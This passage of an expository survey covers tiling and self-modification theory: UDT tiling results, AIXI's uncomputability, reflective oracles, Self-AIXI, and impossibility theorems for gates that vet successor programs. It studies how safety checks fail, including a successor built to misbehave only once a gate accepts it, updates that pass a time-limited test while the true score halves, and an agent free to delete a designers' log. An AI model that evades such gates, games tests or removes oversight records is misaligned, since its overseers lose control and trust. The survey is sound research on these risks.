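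The theorem also covers only rewrites that change the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response can't be a further rewrite. It doesn't cover installing a new chess program, which changes the response to a vast number of positions at once. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this limit considerably but not to remove it, because a learning agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time.

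Faith in joint argmax is the hardest assumption to justify. The agent must estimate the value of the best pair's button as well as if it knew which button that was, though it need not know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. If the agent cautiously estimates the value at $9.50, it will prefer the rewrite by 50 cents.

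Such an estimate requires logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The proof also nests expectations inside one another, so the agent must have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 reflection principle to make this rigorous, but note that it would still not be computationally feasible.

Replacing the omniscient prior with a logical inductor creates a new difficulty, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs and an inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) counts the need to supply a prior as a drawback of UDT.

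Sometimes an updateless agent should use what it learns. Suppose Omega's coin is biased and you first see some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay whenever the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues likewise want an agent to use the results of its own thinking unless it has a good reason not to. They have ideas for achieving this but no theorem yet.

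### Replacing omniscience with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes a remedy. The manuscript has no named author or date, but it cites work from September 2025 and was online by June 2026. It appears on the website of Ed, a researcher in alignment and quantitative finance who is studying for a doctorate in mathematics. He lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects, so he is probably Eduard Kapelko, whose *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) reports an experiment, unrelated to tiling, on removing deception from a small language model. There is no sign that Demski or anyone else has checked the new proofs.

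The first step is convincing. If faith in joint argmax holds only up to an error ε, the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε, because the error does not grow in the rest of the proof. In the button game, if the agent's estimate is 50 cents too low, it prefers a rewrite by at most 50 cents.

In the manuscript, the agent then faces the same problem repeatedly. It considers hypotheses, each with a recommended pair of actions and a predicted reward, and stops relying on those that overestimate the reward. Averaged over all rounds, the difference in value between the best pair and the pair it chooses shrinks to zero. Errors in the coordination and knowledge steps also shrink to zero on average, provided that the agent's beliefs about the relevant comparisons match how often those comparisons turn out true and its estimates track the rewards it receives. The amount by which it prefers any rewrite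 to its best ordinary action also shrinks to zero on average.

This result still requires independence, meaning that the agent's action after one observation gives no information about its action after the other. The manuscript illustrates why with two options for the first action. Option A is worth 0.9 if the second action is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while option B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if A always goes with the bad second action and B with the good one, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B.

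Independence is a strong restriction for UDT, whose main attraction is that it handles decisions that depend on each other. The proof also requires one first action that is best whatever the second action is. The button game has no such action, because green is the best first action if the second is green, and red is best if the second is red. The proof also assumes that the action with the highest true value is not a rewrite. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the proof then mainly has to show that the agent's estimates approach the true values. The manuscript therefore seems to overstate its result when it claims to have completely removed the need for omniscience wherever independence holds.

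It offers two ways to drop independence. The first requires the agent's actual action to be the best response to every action it could take after the other observation, which again excludes the button game. The second requires the agent to try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. The agent can then learn what the rewrite is worth without installing it, by choosing to press green twice and seeing that this earns $10. This version doesn't need to assume independence, that there is a single best first action, or that the best action is not a rewrite. It is more promising than the first, but it requires that the problem repeat with the same average rewards and that the agent survive its experiments.

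The manuscript leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, with its own prices. Demski is working on the related question of when one inductor should trust another. His mentor profile for MATS, a research training programme, is titled *Abram Demski* and describes a model with one inductor for the progress of human science and philosophy and another for the progress of AI.

### Not wanting to change and changing safely

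The 2025 theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. In the first row of the button table, plain green and green with the rewrite are tied under the agent's own prior, so it may choose either. Everitt and colleagues' theorem for realistic agents goes further by guaranteeing good successors however the agent breaks ties.

That theorem assumes that the agent gives every percept a positive probability, an assumption Demski and colleagues do not make. Suppose the chess program is certain that no opponent will ever offer it a draw. A rewrite that makes it resign if offered a draw does not change its expected utility, so the rewrite ties with leaving the code alone. If the program installs the rewrite and an opponent does offer a draw, it will resign even if it was about to win.

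Errors that vanish on average leave even more room for harm. An agent might wrongly prefer a rewrite in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and in no others. It would then be wrong in 11 of the first 1,024 rounds, or about 1%, and in 21 of the first 1,048,576, or about 0.002%. Its average error rate approaches zero, but it never stops making the mistake. If it can act on its preference in any of those rounds and the rewrite is permanent, a single mistake is enough to cause lasting harm.

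Both kinds of theorem also define harm by the agent's own utility function. If the chess program keeps a log for its designers that doesn't affect its games, deleting the log doesn't change the program's utility, so neither theorem rules it out. To protect such a safeguard, the designers would need an agent that strictly prefers to keep it.

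## Why the ideal chooser cannot be computed

Everitt and colleagues' theorem for realistic agents requires an initial policy that is exactly optimal according to the agent's own beliefs. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the best-known definition of such a policy for an agent that starts with almost no knowledge of its environment. No program can calculate what AIXI would do. AIXI is also badly suited to choosing a successor, because its hypotheses include no machine as capable as itself and no change to how it will make later choices.

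### The formula

AIXI considers every environment that a program can generate. Let ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) be the probability that the environment ν returns the percepts e₁…eₜ in response to the actions a₁…aₜ. AIXI averages the environments into a mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Every percept e includes a reward r. The value of taking action a after the history h is

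Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ max Q(hae, a′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts and the maximum over the possible next actions a′. AIXI takes the action with the highest Q.

No program can calculate the ideal chooser's mixture. Suppose a program could calculate the mixture's forecasts for environments that return one bit per step and ignore the agent's actions. We could then write an environment that calculates each forecast and returns whichever bit has the lower forecast probability. If this environment's program is 100 bits long, its weight is at least 2^−100, so the mixture assigns at least that probability to any series of bits the environment returns. But each bit has a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the first 101 bits is at most 2^−101, which contradicts the lower bound of 2^−100.

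The difficulty comes from programs that may never halt. Suppose two programs, 10 and 12 bits long, both reproduce the history so far. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the 10-bit program gets 80% of the total. A third program, 9 bits long, has run for a billion steps without any output. If it eventually produces the same history, it should get 8/13 of the total, or about 62%, and the forecast may reverse. Otherwise, the 80% was right. AIXI can't leave out the programs that hang, because no program can identify them all.

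### How far AIXI is from computable

A program can approach the mixture's forecasts by running more environments for more steps, so the forecasts are limit-computable. Choosing the best action is harder. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites Jan Leike and Hutter's results that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, but a version that chooses an action within some small margin of the best one is. Wyeth and Hutter add that the exact version may be as hard as problems that a program with a device for deciding halting could solve only in the limit.

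The margin helps when two actions are tied. Suppose both are worth exactly 5. After n rounds of calculation, one action's estimate is 5 + 1/n and the other's is 5 − 1/n, and the actions trade places every round. Both estimates converge to 5, but the trading never stops. A program that switches only when the other action looks better by more than 0.01 stops switching by round 200. In other cases, the same rule may leave it with an action about 0.01 worse than the best.

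Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl admits a program only if it finds a proof of limited length that the program never overestimates its reward. For each decision, it follows the admitted program with the highest estimate.

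AIXItl excludes any policy that is too long, too slow or too hard to prove things about, so its guarantee covers only the policies that remain. It is also far too slow to use. With a length limit of l = 100 bits and a time limit of t = 1,000 steps, a decision can take about 10³³ steps, or some 40 million years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. Because AIXItl far exceeds its own time limit, it is not among the policies it considers.

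### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

A mixture is sure to learn an environment only if it gives that environment positive weight, a condition game theorists call having a grain of truth. If the true environment has a weight of 2^−100, the mixture's total prediction error is at most 100 bits, however long it runs. If the weight is 0, there is no such limit.

AIXI gives a weight of 0 to any world that contains a second AIXI, because a program generating that world would have to calculate the second AIXI's moves, which no program can do. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If two AIXI agents play, neither has a hypothesis that correctly describes its opponent, so nothing guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

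Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses, the second agent's beliefs change, and its best policy may too. We then have to add that new policy to the first agent's hypotheses, which may change the first agent's policy, and so on. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents that use it.

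Every real machine is computable, so AIXI could learn to predict a copy that only approximates it. But the approximation has a similar problem predicting copies of itself. A program that compares many hypotheses usually takes longer to run than any one of them, so a limit on the running time of its hypotheses tends to exclude programs like itself.

AIXI also assumes all its later choices will be optimal, because its formula takes the maximum over every later action. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to be running the player's mind. An ignorant agent similarly expects its present policy to make all later choices.

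Suppose AIXI plays chess with a discount factor of 0.9 and expects a reward of 0.6 per game. Pressing a button gives a one-time bonus of 0.1 but replaces AIXI's program with one that resigns every later game. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its program changes. The nearest substitute is an environment that ignores AIXI's moves after the button press and counts every later game as a loss. Until AIXI presses the button, this environment looks the same as one in which the button is harmless. Unless AIXI has seen what happened to similar machines, it can weigh the two environments only by their simplicity. If it gives the harmful environment probability q, its expected total reward is 0.7 + 5.4 × (1 − q) for pressing and 6 for not pressing. AIXI therefore presses the button if q is below about 1.9%.

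If AIXItl's output were connected to its own program memory, it could rewrite itself, but its guarantee would no longer hold once it did. It would also probably overwrite itself with something useless before it had learned what its outputs do.

### Putting actions and percepts in one sequence

Wyeth and Hutter study a direct way to make AIXI part of its world. Their joint AIXI uses a single mixture over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same rules have to explain both. But the agent's actions still come from an uncomputable policy, which is outside the mixture.

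This can spoil even very simple predictions. In one example, the environment repeats the agent's latest action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole series of percepts falls to 0, while AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps it above a fixed positive number. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen to make the joint mixture predict badly, and joint AIXI might never produce one, so the result does not prove that joint AIXI would behave badly.

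Wyeth and Hutter also report a partial remedy, which is to rescale the mixture's forecasts so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. The rescaled mixture can learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question.

### Reflective oracles

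In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano found a set of hypotheses large enough to include the agents that use it. Their method relies on a reflective oracle. Each query to the oracle is a question of the form "Does program T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where p is a fraction. T may toss coins and consult the same oracle.

The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so it does not have to decide whether T halts.

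Turing's argument about halting suggests a way to trap such an oracle. Let D be a program that queries the oracle about D itself with p = 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability r, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. There are three cases:

- If r is less than 1/2, D outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so r would have to be 1.
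- If r is more than 1/2, D outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so r would have to be 0.
- If r is exactly 1/2, D outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Other thresholds work similarly. If D uses p = 0.9, the oracle must answer yes 10% of the time, so that D outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.9.

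An oracle has to be consistent in this way for all programs at once. Its answers affect how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a consistent set of answers exists. They used a fixed-point argument like the one that proves every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. The proof doesn't show how to find such a set of answers.

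Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make guesses about the oracle's answers that converge to the right ones. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than anything known for exact AIXI, because it suggests a procedure that approximates the agent more closely the longer it runs. Wyeth and colleagues also show that the hypotheses that result from using such an oracle include every computable environment and none that is harder to compute than a limit-computable one.

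### Choosing an action with the oracle

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The agent can be part of such an environment only if it is also a program with access to the oracle, so it must be able to choose a best action even when two are tied.

Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to break ties. Suppose the actions A and B have values V(A) and V(B) between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

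½ × [V(A) − V(B) + 1]

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, the answer is yes, and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. The agent never has to wait for two estimates to stop trading places.

Each agent's hypotheses therefore include a world with several of these agents. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if such agents play a known game repeatedly, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, agents that care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. In unknown games, the agents need extra exploration. One method that works is Thompson sampling, where an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts on it for a while.

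All the agents have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for unrelated agents, but more reasonable for an agent predicting itself. It also seems reasonable for a successor, because the agent writes the successor's code and can have it consult the same oracle.

### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI can represent its equals, but it still plans as if it will make every later choice optimally. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts those choices instead. It has a second mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be running, and learns about its policy by observing its own actions. The value of an action becomes

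Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ Σ ζ(a′ | hae) Q(hae, a′)].

Self-AIXI's formula differs from AIXI's only in replacing the maximum over next actions with an average over predicted next actions. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q, so it improves on its predicted policy by one step.

Suppose a chess program can spend today preparing an opening, which lowers its chance of winning today's game by 0.2. Playing the opening tomorrow would raise its chance of winning tomorrow's game by 0.3. (We ignore discounting and later games.) AIXI prepares the opening because it assumes that it will play the opening tomorrow. Self-AIXI prepares the opening only if it assigns a probability above two-thirds to playing it.

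Repeated one-step improvements can add up to long-range planning. Once ζ has learned that the agent always improves its policy by one step, its forecasts include that improvement. Improving on the forecast by another step then amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues showed that under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's.

One condition was that the mixture ζ must give some weight to the policy that Self-AIXI actually follows. That policy depends on ζ, so the condition is circular, and Catt and colleagues did not construct a mixture that meets it. Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues both constructed one independently, using reflective oracles. A self-predicting agent can therefore have beliefs about its own policy that include the policy it actually follows.

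### Accurate predictions can still lead to bad choices

Catt and colleagues also needed a condition on actions the agent rarely takes. Roughly, the agent's predicted policy must not fall short of the best policy by much more after an unusual action than after a typical one. They conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses.

Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. They considered agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead. For such an agent, they constructed a computable environment and a programming language for measuring simplicity such that the agent never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though those beliefs include the true environment as a possibility.

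The opening example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the program gives itself only a 50% chance of using the opening tomorrow, so it doesn't prepare it. If it had prepared the opening, it would have used it, because that would have been its best move. But because it never prepares, it never corrects the 50%. Its prediction about an action it never takes remains wrong, even though all its predictions about what it actually does may be accurate.

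Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent approaches the policy that is best according to its own beliefs as the number of steps it plans ahead grows without limit and its calculation errors shrink to zero. But those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't try.

### One set of beliefs about the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues consider whole universes, each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. An agent's action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in. With a reflective oracle, each agent's hypotheses include a universe that contains several such agents.

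Meulemans and colleagues also prove that another kind of oracle exists, which answers questions about the mixture's own forecasts. Unlike a reflective oracle, which must divide up the missing probability of programs that hang arbitrarily, this oracle leaves it out. But it requires all agents to start with the same beliefs and limits how many queries they can make per action, so they can only approximate planning over a finite number of steps.

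The embedded approach can help an agent trust a successor that reasons the same way. In Demski and colleagues' button game, an agent wins $10 if it presses green twice. If the agent thinks its later self has a 50% chance of pressing green, whatever it presses now, then pressing green now is worth $5. An embedded agent may treat pressing green now as evidence that its later self will also press green. If this raises the probability to 95%, pressing green now is worth $9.50, and a rewrite that guarantees green the second time adds only 50 cents.

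It can also give an agent false reasons never to change. Suppose a chess program assigns a 99% probability to a universe where it keeps its code and wins 60% of its games, and 1% to a universe where it rewrites itself and loses every game. Rewriting would rule out the first universe, so the program would expect to lose every game. It therefore keeps its code and never finds out that the new version would have won. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make the policy look optimal and that the agent never has reason to revise.

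### Why a faster successor is worth nothing extra

Valuing a successor involves accounting for its computing time as well as predicting its behaviour. In all of these models, the environment waits until the agent has finished its calculation, so two programs that follow the same policy have the same value. If two versions of the chess program always make the same moves, but one takes a second per move and the other takes an hour, the agent would not give up even 0.01 of reward to install the faster one. A Gödel machine's utility, by contrast, includes the time it spends computing.

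Reflective AIXI can still recognise that speed matters for other machines. A computable world can contain a chess clock and a laptop, and the agent can predict that a slow chess engine on the laptop will run out of time. It could therefore rank two engines that might play in its place. But it would not prefer either engine to itself, because it could make the same moves as that engine whenever they were best. Handing over control would be at best as good as keeping it, unless the environment rewarded the agent for handing over.

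Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computation the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say that it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A limit-computable oracle does not settle the question, because a program's guesses are only guaranteed to become right eventually and may be no better after an hour than after a second.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that extra reasoning gives an imperfect predictor more computation but no new information. An ideal agent already has the right forecast, so extra reasoning is redundant for it. A faster successor offers more computation in the same time. To value that advantage, a theory would have to model an agent whose beliefs improve with computing time, as a logical inductor's do, and weigh the improvement against the time it takes.

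## Why no program can recognise every improvement

An agent could choose good successors without calculating AIXI's values. It would only need to tell whether each program it might install is better than the one it is running. But any program that always answers this question must sometimes get it wrong, however much time it takes.

### Rice's theorem

The general result behind this limit is more than 70 years old. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied the sets of numbers that programs can list, but his theorem is easier to state for programs that turn inputs into outputs. It concerns properties that meet two conditions:

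- The property is extensional, meaning that it depends only on which output the program gives for each input, if any. "Returns a legal move in every position" is extensional, and "has fewer than 10,000 lines of code" is not.
- The property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it.

Rice's theorem states that for any such property, no program can always halt and correctly determine which programs have it.

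The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program R could decide the property. Programs that never halt on any input all behave alike, so either all of them have the property or none do. Assume none do (otherwise, use the opposite property), and let g be a program that has it. To find out whether a program a halts on an input x, we write a program t. On any input, t first runs a on x and ignores the result, then does whatever g would do. If a halts on x, t behaves exactly like g and has the property. If a runs forever on x, t never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. We could therefore use R to determine whether a halts on x, which no program can do in general.

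Whether a successor is better is the kind of question Rice's theorem covers. Let p be the agent's present program, and suppose that a program's score depends only on what it computes. Then "scores higher than p" is an extensional property. It is also non-trivial unless p already has the highest possible score, because p lacks the property and any better program has it.

Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem in a similar way, but with a fixed pass mark instead of a comparison. Their self-improving program can reach every improvement because it can rewrite all of its own code. However, it has no test that always halts and recognises every improvement.

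Rice's theorem does not cover improvements that leave a program's outputs unchanged, such as making it faster or shorter, but similar limits apply to some of these. For example, a program that never halts on any input behaves the same as a one-line endless loop. A test that recognised every case where a shorter program can safely replace a long one would therefore recognise every program that never halts.

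The problem remains even if we consider only programs that always halt. Rice proved that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of the set of numbers such programs output. For example, no program can determine, for every always-halting program, whether it ever outputs the number 5.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply these ideas directly to self-modification. In their model, each agent is a program with a true score J, which may be uncomputable. A gate V takes the present program p and a proposed successor q. It always halts, and it either accepts or rejects q. We would like the gate to have two properties:

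- **Reliable:** it accepts q only if J(q) > J(p).
- **Complete:** it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

(Moser and colleagues call a reliable gate "sound", but this is different from the soundness of a theory.)

Their Theorem 1 states that no gate has both properties, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 for a program that outputs anything else or never halts. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any gate V, Kleene's recursion theorem provides a program q that can use its own code to do the following on input 0:

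1. Run V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not reliable. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete. V always halts, so one of these must happen.

In the chess example, q would be a successor that first computes whether the gate accepts it, then resigns every game if it is accepted and plays better than the present program if it is rejected. The gate can't determine what q will do just by running it, because q would run the gate, which would run q again, and the gate would never halt.

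The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. The score could be the expected reward in some environment or the success rate on a set of tasks. We let q run the worse program if the gate accepts q and the better one if the gate rejects q.

Each gate misjudges some program q, though another gate may judge q correctly. Designers could add an exception for q, but the amended gate would misjudge some other program. Every gate must make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into a perfect gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

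Moser and colleagues consider several ways to protect the gate. Keeping its code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, so the gate still lacks one of the two properties. Giving the gate a memory doesn't help, because in each memory state it acts as an ordinary gate, which some program defeats. The theorem also applies to an agent made up of several programs that exchange messages, as long as replacing the one under review can change the score, because a single program can simulate them all. It does not apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a program, but this doesn't show that a human would make fewer errors.

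### Finding one improvement

An agent needs to find only one good successor, not judge every possible one. Moser and colleagues therefore also consider a searcher, which receives the present program p and the code of a program that generates an endless list of proposals. The searcher must always halt and return either a proposal from the list that is better than p or the answer "none". It may answer "none" only if the list contains no improvement.

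By Theorem 2, no searcher can do this for every list. For any searcher S, the proof constructs a list with a special program q in first place and copies of p everywhere else. On input 0, q runs S on this list and outputs 0 if S returns q, and 1 otherwise. (Kleene's theorem again allows q to refer to the list that contains it.) If S returns q, then q scores 0, so S has chosen a program no better than p. If S returns p or "none", then q scores 1, so S has missed an improvement.

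Theorem 2 also follows quickly from Theorem 1, although Moser and colleagues say the searcher's task seems easier than the gate's because the searcher only has to find one improvement and can read the code that generates the list. To judge any program q, we could give the searcher the list q, p, p, p and so on. A perfect searcher would return q exactly when q is better than p, so we could use it as a perfect gate. The longer proof is still useful because it constructs a list on which a given searcher fails.

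The task is impossible because the searcher has to halt even when the list contains no improvement. A searcher that knows p scores 0 and is allowed to run forever can run the proposals side by side, adding a new one each round, and return the first that outputs 1. This method never returns a bad proposal, and it finds an improvement whenever there is one. But if there is none, the search never ends, and the agent never learns that it can stop waiting.

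### Tossing coins

Moser and colleagues prove that the impossibility in Theorem 1 extends to gates that toss coins, even though q can't be sure what such a gate will decide. No gate that halts whatever the coins show can keep its probability of a wrong answer to at most 1/3 on every pair of programs.

A gate of this kind can toss only a limited number of coins for any given pair. This follows from König's lemma, which states that a branching tree is finite if it has no endless path and finitely many branches at each point. An ordinary program can therefore try every possible series of tosses and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. If the gate tosses three coins and accepts in six of the eight cases, the probability is 75%.

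The ordinary program accepts whenever this probability is at least 1/2. If q is better than p, the gate accepts with a probability of at least 2/3, so the program accepts. Otherwise the probability is at most 1/3, so the program rejects. The program would therefore be a perfect gate, contradicting Theorem 1. The same argument works for any error limit below 1/2. But it requires the limit to hold for every pair, so the result does not rule out a gate that is usually right about the successors an agent is likely to meet.

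### What a gate that demands proofs will miss

A gate is trivially reliable if it rejects every successor, and trivially complete if it accepts every one. A more useful reliable gate accepts a successor only when given a proof, in a fixed formal theory, that the successor is better than the present program. The Gödel machine is one such design. Checking a proof always finishes, and if the theory is sound, every successor the gate accepts is an improvement.

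However, Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. For the score in Theorem 1, the argument has three steps:

1. A program can list all the pairs (p, q) that the gate would accept if someone supplied the right proof. It goes through every finite string of symbols and checks whether the string is a proof that one program is better than another.
2. No program can list all the pairs in which q really is better than p. Suppose one could, and let g be a program that outputs 1. The pair (p, g) would then be on the list exactly when p does not output 1. To find out whether any given p outputs 1, we could run p and the listing program side by side, and wait until p outputs 1 or (p, g) appears. One of these would have to happen, so we could solve a problem that Rice's theorem shows to be unsolvable.
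3. If the theory is sound, every pair that the gate can accept is a real improvement. Suppose the gate missed only finitely many others. We could add those to the list from step 1 and obtain the complete list that step 2 rules out. The gate therefore misses infinitely many.

With this score, the only difficulty is proving that the present program, p, scores 0. If q outputs 1, a record of its run proves it. But if p runs forever, the theory may be unable to prove that p never outputs 1. If the theory can prove that p scores 0, every improvement on p has a proof.

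Proving that the successor is good is also hard with other scores. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts on every input and 0 otherwise, and the theory proves that p hangs on some input. Then the improvements on p are all the programs that halt on every input. No program can list exactly these. If one could, we could write a program that, on input n, runs the nth program on the list on input n and adds 1 to the result. This new program would always halt, but it would differ from every program on the list. So even when the present program has a known fault, a gate that requires proofs misses infinitely many programs that would fix it.

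The program that defeats an ordinary gate causes less trouble for a gate that requires proofs, because such a gate judges a successor together with its proof. Suppose q runs the gate on itself with a particular proof c, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the theory is sound, the gate must reject, so q outputs 1 and is an improvement. Records of this calculation and of p's output yield a new, valid proof that q is better than p. The gate will accept q if someone submits this new proof.

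### Limiting the time and the number of proposals

A searcher can again be guaranteed to halt and make no errors if the score depends only on what a program does within a time limit. For example, let J_T be 1 for a program that outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 for all others. Moser and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives a searcher that always halts and makes no errors as judged by J_T. The searcher runs each program for at most T steps, considers at most B proposals, and limits the number of steps for generating each proposal.

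The searcher runs the present program for up to T steps. It then generates the first B proposals one at a time, skips any that take too long to generate, and runs the others for up to T steps each. It returns the first one whose limited score is higher than the present program's, or "none" if there isn't one. If T is a million, B is 100 and each proposal may take up to 100,000 steps to generate, the searcher simulates at most 111 million steps. The limits can also vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can always calculate them.

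Moser and colleagues also formalized all three theorems in Lean.

Under the limited score, the program q from Theorem 2 no longer makes the searcher err. This program has to run the searcher, which simulates q. To finish within T steps, q would therefore have to simulate its own entire run and still have time to produce an output. This is impossible because the simulation takes at least as long as the run. So q exceeds the time limit and scores 0, and the searcher correctly passes over it. But if q keeps running, its run of the searcher eventually ends without choosing q, and q outputs 1. By the true score, q was an improvement that the searcher missed.

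Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to agents that interact with an environment. They assume finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, and limited computing time for the agent in each round. They also assume that all probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can calculate. The expected reward is then a finite sum, so a gate can compare two programs exactly. But the sum may be far too long to calculate in practice. If an opponent has 30 possible replies on each of 40 moves, there are about 10⁵⁹ sequences of replies.

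If the rewards can be any computable real numbers, comparing two expected rewards exactly may be impossible even with unlimited time, because they may agree in every digit calculated so far. The gate can then require the new expected reward to be higher by a fixed margin, but it will again reject some smaller improvements.

### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

An agent can keep improving by a limited score while getting steadily worse by the true one. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs that attempt a set of tasks. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually completes, and the limited score is the number it completes within the time limit.

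The starting program completes all ten tasks, but it always waits until just after the time limit before it answers. Each update makes one slow task fast and causes the program to fail at another:

| Program | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
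| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is perfect by the limited score accepts all five updates, even though none of the programs is designed to predict or deceive it. The gate does not detect that the agent is losing slow successes because the limited score does not count them.

A single update could do even more damage. Replacing the starting program with one that completes one task quickly and fails at the other nine would raise the limited score from 0 to 1 but lower the true score from 10 to 1. The losses in this example can't continue forever, because every fast success also counts towards the true score. The true score is therefore never below the limited score, which rises by at least 1 with each accepted update. This guarantee would fail if a program could also do harm after the time limit,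 for example by deleting files, and the true score subtracted points for it.

Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. With a long enough limit, the starting program would score 10 and the final one 5, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if whoever proposes the updates adapts to the testing schedule.

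### How much the worst case matters

The impossibility theorems apply to gates that must be right about every possible program. As Moser and colleagues point out, the theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for particular kinds of program. Rice made a similar point in 1953, noting that special methods would exist for particular functions. For example, a chess program that considers only changes to its table of openings may never have to evaluate a successor that runs the gate on itself.

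Rice's theorem rules out a test for the desired property that works on arbitrary AI systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that designers should instead start with components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Designers can build endlessly many systems this way, and none needs a further test. Like a gate that demands proofs, this method excludes some good systems, in this case those that designers cannot build from such components.

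Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. A standard neural network without loops does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. If the input is L bits long, a computer can check all 2^L possible inputs, though for 1,000 bits that is about 10³⁰¹ inputs. This check is possible because the network has finitely many inputs as well as always halting. Halting alone would not be enough, because Rice's result also covers programs that always halt.

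As an easier option, Melo and colleagues propose a filter that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. Such a filter could stop a chess program from ever making an illegal move. It is less useful for choosing a successor, because one cannot tell from a single move which of two programs will win more games.

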